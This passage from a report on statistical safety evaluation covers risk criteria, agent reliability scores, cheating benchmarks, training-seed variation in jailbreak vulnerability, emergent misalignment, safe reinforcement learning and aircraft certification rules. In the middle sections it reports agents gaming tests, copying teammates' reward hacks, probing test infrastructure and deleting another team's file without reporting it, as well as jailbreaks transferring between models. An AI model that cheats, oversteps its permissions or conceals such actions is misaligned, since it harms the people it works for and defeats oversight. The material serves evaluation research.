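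Suppose a cautious policy gets returns of 5, 5 and 4 in three equally likely environments, and a bold policy gets 10, 10 and −2. Now suppose there is also a fourth environment, where both get −10.

| Environment | Cautious return | Bold return | Cautious regret | Bold regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 (added later) | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

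The five criteria give these results before and after the addition:

| Criterion | Cautious, 3 environments | Bold, 3 environments | Cautious, 4 environments | Bold, 4 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.67 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Level reached in at least half of environments | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst half | 4.33 | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| Minimum | 4 | −2 | −10 | −10 |
| Maximum regret (lower is better) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

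With three environments, the bold policy has the higher mean and the cautious policy has the higher minimum. Adding the fourth environment makes the two minimums equal, although nothing changes in the other three. Maximum regret is still 5 for the cautious policy and 6 for the bold one, because neither policy could have done better in environment 4. CVaR for the worst half also still differs between the policies, because it includes environment 3.

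The percentile criterion ranks the bold policy higher because it is a quantile, so it isn't affected by how bad environment 3 is. With three environments, the cautious policy has the higher CVaR if the chosen share is below about 73%, and the bold policy does if the share is above that.

The mean depends on the weights, which domain randomization takes from the simulator's settings and which may not match the real world. With only the first three environments, the bold policy has the higher mean unless environment 3 has a weight above 5/11, or about 45%. If environment 3 is a rare fault with a weight of 1%, the mean is 9.88 for the bold policy and 4.99 for the other policy. A company that knows how often the fault occurs and can tolerate an occasional −2 should take the bold policy. If somebody can cause the fault on purpose, the 1% weight is no longer reliable.

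One weakness of regret as a safety criterion is that adding a policy nobody would use can change the regret of the other policies. Suppose a reckless policy returns 20 in environment 1 and −100 in the other three. The best return in environment 1 is now 20, so the maximum regret rises to 15 for the cautious policy and 10 for the bold one, which makes the bold policy the better of the two by this criterion.

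Regret also leaves out any harm that every available policy would cause. In environment 4, both policies lose 10 but have zero regret. If the designer could also leave the agent switched off, for a return of 0 in every environment, that third policy would have the highest minimum return, and all three would have a maximum regret of 10. Regret can therefore depend on whether the designer counts "don't deploy" as a policy.

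CVaR over environments also differs from CVaR over episodes. An agent might get a return of 0 in every episode of one environment, and 100 or −100 with equal probability in another. Its expected return is 0 in both, so only CVaR over episodes distinguishes them.

### Changed settings for language-model agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how language-model agents cope when their surroundings change. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-task validation set of GAIA, which tests web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second was τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, with agents changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found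 errors in the other 24.

They made three kinds of change. They injected faults, such as failed calls to a tool, with a probability of 20%. They altered the format of the tools' interfaces and data, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently. And they reworded each task in five ways that kept its meaning. For each kind, the robustness score is

min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, 1),

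and overall robustness is the plain average of the three scores.

A robustness score averaged over three kinds of change can hide a serious weakness to one of them. If an agent keeps its full accuracy under faults and new formats but loses half of it when tasks are reworded, its scores are 1, 1 and 0.5, and its average robustness is 0.83. An agent that loses a sixth of its accuracy under each kind of change also scores 0.83. The first agent would be a poor choice for a service whose customers all phrase their requests differently.

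The cap at 1 prevents a gain under one kind of change from making up for a loss under another. Within each kind, gains and losses on different tasks can still cancel out. If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks before a format change and only the other 50 afterward, it scores 1, even though the change reversed the result of every task. The score also measures change rather than quality, so an agent whose accuracy stays at 20% gets 1, while one that drops from 90% to 81% gets 0.9.

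Most models scored close to the maximum under faults and format changes, but they varied widely in how well they handled reworded requests. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a failed tool seems a bigger obstacle than a rephrased request. The high scores may partly reflect mild tests. The researchers used one fault rate and a medium intensity of format change, and they left out deliberate attacks. They acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the shifts that agents meet in practice.

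The overall reliability score combines robustness, predictability and consistency. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Consistency is the average of three scores for repeated runs, which measure whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources. To calculate the outcome score, the researchers ran each task five times and used the formula (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs. The result is 1 for five successes or five failures and 0.36 for four successes out of five. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes split four to one or five to nothing.

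Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers set the temperature to zero for models that allow it, so ordinary deployments at higher temperatures may be even less consistent. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

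How much these scores matter in practice depends on whether somebody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

### Why safety has a separate score

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because severe violations are rare, and a good average on everything else could hide them. An agent that scores 0.9 each on consistency, predictability and robustness but only 0.5 on safety would still average 0.8 if safety were included. They treat a decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, which gains elsewhere cannot offset.

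The safety score itself still contains an average:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation) × (mean severity of violations).

Another language model looks for violations in each task and rates their severity as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). Each task gets the severity of its worst violation, and the researchers average these severities over the tasks with violations. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99, and so does one with a low-severity violation in 4%. Since 1 is the highest severity, exposing every customer's data would count as much as low-severity violations in four tasks.

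The researchers also report violations by severity, which is more useful for a hard constraint. A company could require that high-severity violations stay below a stated rate, regardless of how many minor ones occur. On τ-bench, the newest models had the fewest violations, and high-severity ones were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

### A cheating rate averaged over 25 scenarios

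Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat, described earlier, averages over environments in a simpler way. It spreads 25 scenarios over 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

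If the mean weights all 25 scenarios equally, the worst scenario's rate is at least the mean and at most 25 times the mean, since the other 24 rates can't be below zero. It also can't exceed 100%.

| Model | Mean over 25 scenarios | Possible rate in the worst scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.8% to 20% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 1.1% to about 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 4.1% to 100% |
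| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 8.0% to 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 62.8% to 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra therefore can't have cheated in much more than a fifth of the runs of any scenario, while Claude Fable 5.2 could have cheated in every run of one scenario. At the other end, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated at least once in 16 or more scenarios, because 15 scenarios at 100% would give a mean of only 60%. These limits apply to the 25 scenarios in the test, and a company's own setting may be worse than any of them.

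The mean also gives some environments more weight than others. With 25 scenarios across 11 environments, at least one environment has three or more. An agent that cheats only there would get a higher score than one that cheats equally often but only in an environment with a single scenario.

For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal reports a mean cheating rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The interval describes uncertainty about the mean, so the rate in a particular scenario can easily fall outside it. Faisal says Gray Swan publishes the data for each model and environment, so a company can look up the environments most like its own instead of relying on the mean. It should also check what the cheating consisted of, because deleting another team's file and fooling an automatic scorer count the same in the rate.

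### Instructions and other agents

A model's instructions are part of its environment, and the company deploying it can change them. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs on average with the ordinary instructions and in 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure.

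Stricter instructions reduced cheating on average across the models but increased it in four of them, so a company that uses one of those four might be better off without the strict instructions. Kouremetis ran each model only once per task under each set of instructions, so a single extra case of cheating raises a model's rate by 4.3 percentage points. Small increases may therefore be due to chance, and a company should repeat the comparison on its own model. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure, which might do more damage in a real deployment.

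Other agents can also be part of the environment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in all. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

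In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A network's average cheating rate therefore depends on how many agents have a cheating neighbour. The average is 6.2% if 10% of agents have one, and 23% if half do. A tester can't set this share in advance, as they could set the weights in domain randomization, because every agent that starts to cheat exposes its neighbours to cheating.

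The effect also carried over to new tasks. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record of teammates' work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A test that starts every task with a fresh agent would miss this difference, even if it used the same tasks and tools as the deployment.

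## Training runs: one random seed behind every copy

A developer normally trains one model, tests it and ships it, so all users get copies of the same weights (the numbers that make up a finished model). Those weights depend partly on the training run's random seed. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

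The random choices in training happen once, before release, whereas a model makes new random choices in each response. Asking again or switching to another copy doesn't change the choices made in training.

### A steady method and a lottery

Suppose a developer can choose between two training methods. With the steady method, every run produces a model that gives harmful responses 1% of the time. With the lottery method, one run in 100 produces a model that always gives harmful responses, and the other 99 produce models that never do.

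| | Steady method | Lottery method |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful rate over runs | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful responses among a million from the shipped model | about 10,000 | none (99% chance) or all million (1% chance) |
| Chance that two copies both fail on the same task | 0.01% | 1% |

Let p be the harmful rate of the run that ships, and N the number of responses its copies give. If the responses are independent once the run is fixed, then

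variance of the harmful share = variance of p between runs + (average of p(1 − p)) / N.

For the steady method, the variance is 0 + 0.0099/N, which shrinks towards zero as more people use the model. For the lottery method, it is 0.0099 + 0 however many people use the model, which gives a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Having more users averages out the randomness in individual responses but not the randomness in the training run, which all users share.

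The last row of the table matters for companies that have one copy of a model check another's work. With the steady method, the checker fails independently and cuts the failure rate a hundredfold. The checker doesn't help at all with the lottery method, because both copies share the same defect and fail together.

Testing the finished model helps far more with the lottery method. A single test response shows whether the run is bad, whereas 100 responses from a steady model have only a 63% chance of including a harmful one. But if the model from a bad run misbehaves only in situations that the tests leave out, such as handling payments, the developer still ships it without knowing whether the run was bad.

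Some training runs go wrong by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, had unusual accuracy, and only those two had sudden spikes in their training error. A developer would probably notice such spikes, but a run that is harmful only in rare situations might not have them.

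The other runs of each size had similar average accuracy but often gave different answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The same recipe, different jailbreaks

The small models in PolyPythias were not trained to refuse requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety-trained models from different runs of the same recipe are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

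The study started with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion parameters, three from each of 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of training text with particular choices of source, filtering and mixing. Each of the 75 models then went through the same safety post-training in two separate runs, with only the order of the examples changed, which gave 150 models. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another language model judged which responses were refusals.

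Each model therefore has a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates. Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the lists for each pair of models, which is close to 1 if the same prompts tend to work on both. Each rate is estimated from only 20 responses, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations each model would have with itself if tested again. A raw correlation of 0.76 between two models with ρ = 0.95 becomes 0.80.

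| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably work on one and also on the other | Success of one model's most effective prompts on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% as high |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% as high |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% as high |

A prompt "reliably works" if the model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time. The most effective prompts are the top tenth for each model. A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowers it by only another 0.032. The three correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes.

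The seed itself accounts for little of this variation. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, the correlation between any two of the three models averaged only 0.844. Small inconsistencies in graphics processors' calculations can grow over a long training run. A developer that has lost its model therefore can't recover it by repeating the training with the same seed, and should test the new model as a different one.

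Changing the pretraining run also changes which attack looks strongest. Some of the prompts combined harmful requests with 91 attack templates. The template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining seed. Each template's score comes from 5 to 24 prompts, so part of this change is noise. But even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, a new pretraining seed reversed the order 25.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for a new post-training seed.

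Old attacks can still work on a new model. The most effective prompts for one model succeeded 93% as often on another model trained with the same recipe, so an attacker with jailbreaks for last year's model has good reason to try them on this year's. Testers should reuse old attacks too, but they also need to search for new ones, because the new model may have weak spots that the old one lacked.

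### How often a model breaks

The data recipe has much more influence on how often a model fails to refuse than on which prompts it fails to refuse. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain, with an interval of 12% to 70% for the data recipe.

About half of the variance comes from chance in training, so comparing recipes using one model each is risky. Such comparisons put two recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. A single model's rate has a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of its recipe's average, so the difference between two models has a standard error of 3.44 × √2, or 4.9 points. That is larger than the standard deviation of the recipes' own averages, which was 3.5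 points. With three pretraining runs per recipe, the standard error of a recipe's average drops to 1.99 points.

The rates are less trustworthy than the comparisons. The judge missed many refusals and put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but a check against human labels lowered it to 27.8%. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, the models that shared a pretraining run still agreed more closely than those that didn't.

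The experiment's main limit is model size. All the models belong to one family, and the largest has 1 billion parameters. For the one recipe tested at three sizes, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. This range is too narrow to predict the effect in commercial models, which are far larger. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which developers such as OpenAI use heavily. Although it is strong evidence that runs can differ in this way, it is only weak evidence of how much two runs of a leading model would differ.

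### Harm after ordinary fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on their own data. Each fine-tuning run has its own seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two sets of everyday instructions that contained no safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and instruction set, then sent every model 440 unsafe requests.

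In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fulfilled as few as 73% or as many as 82% of the requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that gap may come from randomness in the responses. If every request had the same chance of a harmful response, the highest and lowest results from five tests of a single model would typically differ by up to 5 percentage points, so this randomness alone probably doesn't explain the full 9-point gap.

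The seed matters more when the effect being studied is small. In every case, fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, so a single run would have been enough to notice the problem. Temperature had a smaller effect. On average, the Llama models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped, and Fraser and colleagues note that a researcher with only one run might have concluded otherwise.

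When many companies fine-tune the same model, the average over runs approximates the share of companies that get a harmful model. If 1,000 companies each used the lottery method for fine-tuning, about ten would get a harmful model. But all 1,000 models would share one pretraining run and any weakness it left behind.

### Emergent misalignment in some runs

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow task then behaves harmfully on many unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

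In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested for it in 12 open models with two seeds each. For each seed, they trained one copy of the model on insecure code and one on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences three times. Another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted a run as misaligned if the insecure-code copy scored significantly lower than the secure-code copy. Only two models met this criterion on both seeds.

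| Model | Drop in score, seed 100 | Drop in score, seed 200 | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Seed 200 only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Seed 200 only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Seed 200 only |

The other seven models showed no significant drop on either seed. The table is weaker evidence of all-or-nothing behaviour than the count of two in 12 suggests. On seed 100, Llama-3.1-70B dropped by 0.99 points and was classed as unaffected, while Qwen3-235B dropped by 1.02 and was classed as misaligned. The seeds clearly changed the size of the effect, but the significance threshold turned some differences in size into a split between "unaffected" and "misaligned".

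Two seeds are also too few to show that a model is consistently safe or unsafe. If half of all training runs of a model led to misalignment, two runs would still have the same outcome half the time, with both misaligned in 25% of cases and both fine in 25%.

The seed also matters for prevention. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping fine-tuning early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill it was meant to teach. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because misalignment and task skill were harder to separate in their experiments. Even where early stopping works, the right time to stop differs between runs. The last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A company that chose step 24 after testing the first run would have stopped too late in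 the second.

### Claims about a method and claims about a product

"This training method makes models safe" is a claim about every model the method could produce. To support it, researchers need several runs and should report the spread of the results as well as the mean. In the lottery example, a team that trained one model would have a 99% chance of seeing no harm, and would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful model.

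The usual error bars reflect the limited number of test questions or responses, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between its fine-tuning runs was about twice as large as the variation these error bars cover. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward schemes for reinforcement learning, with three seeds each, on a measure of how much a model's behaviour depends on its reasoning.

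| Reward scheme | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Faithfulness | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

The faithfulness scheme has the higher mean, but a team that trained only one model with each scheme could have got any of nine pairs of results. The faithfulness scheme scores higher in six of those pairs, the accuracy scheme scores higher in two, and one is a tie. Each of the six runs gave a statistically significant result by itself, including the one with the opposite sign.

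"This product is safe" is a claim about one checkpoint, the fixed set of weights that the developer tests and deploys. Users don't need to know how other training runs would have turned out, but the tests must be on the checkpoint they use. Anthropic states that the evaluations in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come from the final versions unless it specifies otherwise, though external testers also worked with other versions from development. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a company that uses one to check the other gets different safeguards but not an independent model.

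A product name can also refer to different checkpoints over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones tested at launch. A customer relying on a launch figure should therefore check whether the model has changed since.

Retraining makes earlier tests less informative, by an amount that depends on what changed. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, reordering the post-training examples left the list of effective jailbreaks almost intact, while a new pretraining run changed it noticeably. Changes near the end of pretraining may matter too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained copies of one partly trained model on different kinds of text for about 1% of its training history. According to Chang and colleagues, the resulting models had similar refusal behavior after the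 first stage of post-training but differed after a further stage that was the same for all of them.

Outsiders may be able to detect a change of pretraining run. Chang and colleagues matched a model to its pretraining run among 75 candidates 98% of the time, using its non-refusal rates on 50 random prompts. They showed this only for models with the same post-training recipe, so the method might not work after a larger update.

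### Reporting the best seed

A team that trains several models and reports only the best one is reporting the maximum over runs. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best model from many seeds performed substantially better than would be expected from a single run. The same applies to safety scores. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 3.44 points, as in Chang and colleagues' data, and follow a normal distribution, the safest of five will score 4.0 points better than the method's mean on average, and the safest of ten 5.3 points better.

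The safest run's score is misleading as a claim about the method, since the next team to use the method will probably get a worse model. Picking that run is still a sensible way to choose a product, but the developer should then test the chosen model again with new prompts and new responses, because part of its lead may be luck in the test. If five runs are equally safe and each test score has a standard error of 2 points, the best score will on average be about 2.3 points better than the true rate, an advantage that a fresh test removes.

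### The cost of repeating large runs

Few teams can afford many pretraining runs. The 75 models in Chang and colleagues' study came from *DataDecide* (2025), whose pretraining experiments took about 820,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, or 94 years on a single chip. Chang and colleagues also cite a project that trained ten models of 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours on the older A100 chip.

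Repeating only the post-training takes much less compute, but it misses a large part of the variation. Chang and colleagues estimate that the post-training seed accounts for 19 of the 51 percentage points of variance due to chance, or 37%. A developer that repeated only this stage would see a correlation of 0.984 between its models and might conclude that the choice of run hardly affects which jailbreaks work.

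A developer can also repeat training on small models instead of large ones, but small models may not have the same problems. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned on both seeds, so a developer that repeated the insecure-code training only on models of 8 billion parameters would probably have missed the effect. A developer that does a single large run can't measure how much its method's results vary at that size, but it can spend its testing budget on the checkpoint it plans to ship.

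## Episodes and years of service: how safety engineering states risk

Suppose an AI agent deletes the wrong file in 1 of every 10,000 actions, and a long task takes 1,000 actions. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one wrong deletion during the task is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or 9.5%. An agent that does one such task a day would delete the wrong file about 37 times a year.

A risk figure therefore needs a stated exposure, meaning the amount of use it covers, such as one action, one episode, one hour or a whole service life. To keep the chance of a wrong deletion in a year to 1%, this agent would need a rate of about 1 in 36 million per action.

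### Harmful actions that come together

The 9.5% depends on the actions being independent. In each row of this table, 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and an episode has 1,000 actions, so the average is 0.1 harmful actions per episode.

| How harmful actions occur | Episodes with any harm | Harmful actions in an affected episode |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one per episode | 10% | 1 |
| Independently | 9.5% | 1.05 on average |
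| In bursts of 20, at most one burst per episode | 0.5% | 20 |
| All 1,000 or none | 0.01% | 1,000 |

If the harm is a misfiled document, the last row is probably the best, because it affects the fewest episodes. If the harm is a wrong payment, 1,000 consecutive errors could bankrupt a customer who would barely notice one.

A first mistake can also make later ones more likely. Vaid's agents, for example, usually cheated once they had seen a teammate cheat. Suppose each action is harmful 1 time in 10,000 until the first mistake, and 1 time in 10 after it. The share of episodes with any harm is still 9.5%, but the average rises from 0.1 to 4.9 harmful actions per episode. A test that starts every action from a clean state would miss this roughly 50-fold increase. If an operator stops the agent at its first mistake, 9.5% of episodes still contain harm, but none contains more than one harmful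 action.

### Three limits on harm per episode

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents to earn rewards while keeping within limits on harm. Each step of an episode has a cost of zero or more, and the episode's cost, C, is the sum. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common ways of limiting cost. Three basic kinds of limit, with a budget of d, are

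- an expected limit: the mean of C over episodes is at most d
- a chance limit: the probability that C exceeds d is at most δ
- an absolute limit: C never exceeds d, which means that P(C ≤ d) = 1.

Wachi and colleagues define the chance limit as a cap on the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. This is equivalent to giving each unsafe state a cost of 1 and setting the budget to 0.

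*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example of a policy that meets the expected limit but fails the other two. The budget is 25, and the policy has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. The table compares this policy with two others, using a chance limit of 5%.

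| Policy | Mean cost | Chance of exceeding 25 | CVaR, worst 10% | Limits it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cost of 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10% | 100 | Expected |
| B: cost of 500 in 4% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 20 | 4% | 200 | Expected, chance |
| C: cost of 20 in every episode | 20 | 0% | 20 | All three |

Policy C passes every limit although its mean is twice A's. Policy B passes the chance limit although its bad episodes reach 20 times the budget, because a chance limit, like a quantile, doesn't depend on how far an episode goes over. Both A and B fail Tetteh and Fleming's own criterion, which requires the CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes to stay within the budget.

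A limit on the expected cost of an episode does imply a weak limit on the chance of a high cost. Costs can't be negative, so the mean is at least 25 times the probability of exceeding 25. A developer who controls only the mean therefore has to keep it at or below 1.25 to guarantee that at most 5% of episodes exceed 25.

By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues describe how researchers use this inequality to replace a limit on that chance, which is hard to optimise directly, with a limit on the expected number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by assigning a penalty of 1 − δ/n to each unsafe state and −δ/n to each safe one, where n is the number of states in an episode.

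1. The δ/n terms add up to δ over the episode, so the total charge is the number of unsafe states minus δ.
2. If the mean total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ.
3. The chance of any unsafe state is then also at most δ.

The replacement is safe but can be far too strict when violations come in bursts. In the table of harmful actions, the agent with bursts of 20 causes harm in 0.5% of episodes, but its expected number of harmful actions per episode is 0.1. It would easily meet a 5% limit on the chance of harm but fail the replacement.

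Discounting can make a limit too lenient. Many learning methods give later rewards and costs less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a harmful action after 500 steps counts for 0.7% as much as one at the start, so an agent that does its damage late in long episodes could stay within the limit. Tetteh and Fleming use discounted costs in training but add up the full costs when they evaluate the finished policies.

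A guarantee that holds with high probability may still limit only an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy chosen during learning keeps its expected cost within the budget. If δ = 0.5%, that probability is at least 99%, but Policy A could satisfy the guarantee and still exceed the budget in one episode out of ten.

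*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares a limit on expected damage with an absolute limit in a tiny environment. Going left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and going right brings neither. Under an absolute limit of five, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, so every episode has five units of damage. Under an expected limit of five, the paper's policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies average five units of reward and five of damage, but the second causes more than five units of damage in 33% of episodes and at least 20 units in 2.6%.

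### What stricter limits cost

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. They set a cost budget of 25 and ran 100 episodes for each trained policy. In all nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

Only one of the nine is clearly safe on average but unsafe in the tail, because the other eight also exceeded the budget on average. That one, an algorithm called CPO, had a mean cost of 19 on one task, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139 and accounted for about 73% of its total cost. It also performed the task poorly, with a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

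The researchers then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on two of the navigation tasks, in 38 training runs. One gave the agent a running balance of its budget, and others penalised the worst episodes directly. As the constraints tightened, the return fell to nearly zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still used more than five times the budget. In two simulated locomotion tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within the budget while keeping the return high.

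Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. Such episodes were common in the locomotion tasks but rare in the navigation tasks. If a company sets a tail limit for an agent, the agent may likewise meet it only by doing very little.

Absolute limits are even harder to meet. If every drive carries some chance of a crash, a driving agent must stay parked to guarantee that it never crashes.

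### Aircraft certification: an average with exceptions

US rules for large passenger aircraft combine averages with worst cases. Rule 25.1309, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) amended in 2024, covers the aircraft's systems, such as its flight controls and electronics. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains one way to comply.

A manufacturer first lists the aircraft's failure conditions, such as the loss of all cockpit displays, and classifies each by its effects. The three most serious of the five classes each have a limit on the average probability per flight hour. In the table, 10⁻⁹ means one in a billion.

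| Class | Effects | Limit per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The average covers all aircraft of the type for their whole operating life. It is the number of times the manufacturer expects the failure condition to occur, divided by the total hours it expects the fleet to fly. Dividing by hours lets one limit apply to both short- and long-haul aircraft. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* explains that large airliners all cruise at about the same speed, so deaths per passenger-mile are roughly proportional to the chance of a catastrophe per hour.

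The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

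The limit thus applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft of a type each fly 60,000 hours, a failure condition exactly at the limit will occur 0.06 times on average during the life of the fleet. A hundred such conditions would cause six catastrophes on average. The FAA warns that its figures are not targets for accident rates. It also doesn't accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates the failure can happen.

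The circular restricts what a manufacturer may average over. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and has a chance of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would meet the limit for catastrophic conditions. But for faults that matter only in certain phases, the FAA divides the chance per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. The result is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which exceeds the limit.

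The calculation also takes the worst case over some weather conditions and averages over others. A manufacturer has to use a probability of 1 for the standard icing conditions in the certification rules, as if every flight met them. For rarer conditions it may use a stated frequency, such as 1 in 100 flight hours for icing from unusually large drops.

### Single failures and common causes

No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. The manufacturer has to assume that any one component or connection will fail during a flight, and show that the aircraft survives. A part that fails once in a trillion hours fails a thousand times less often than the numerical limit allows, but it still violates the rule if its failure alone would bring the aircraft down.

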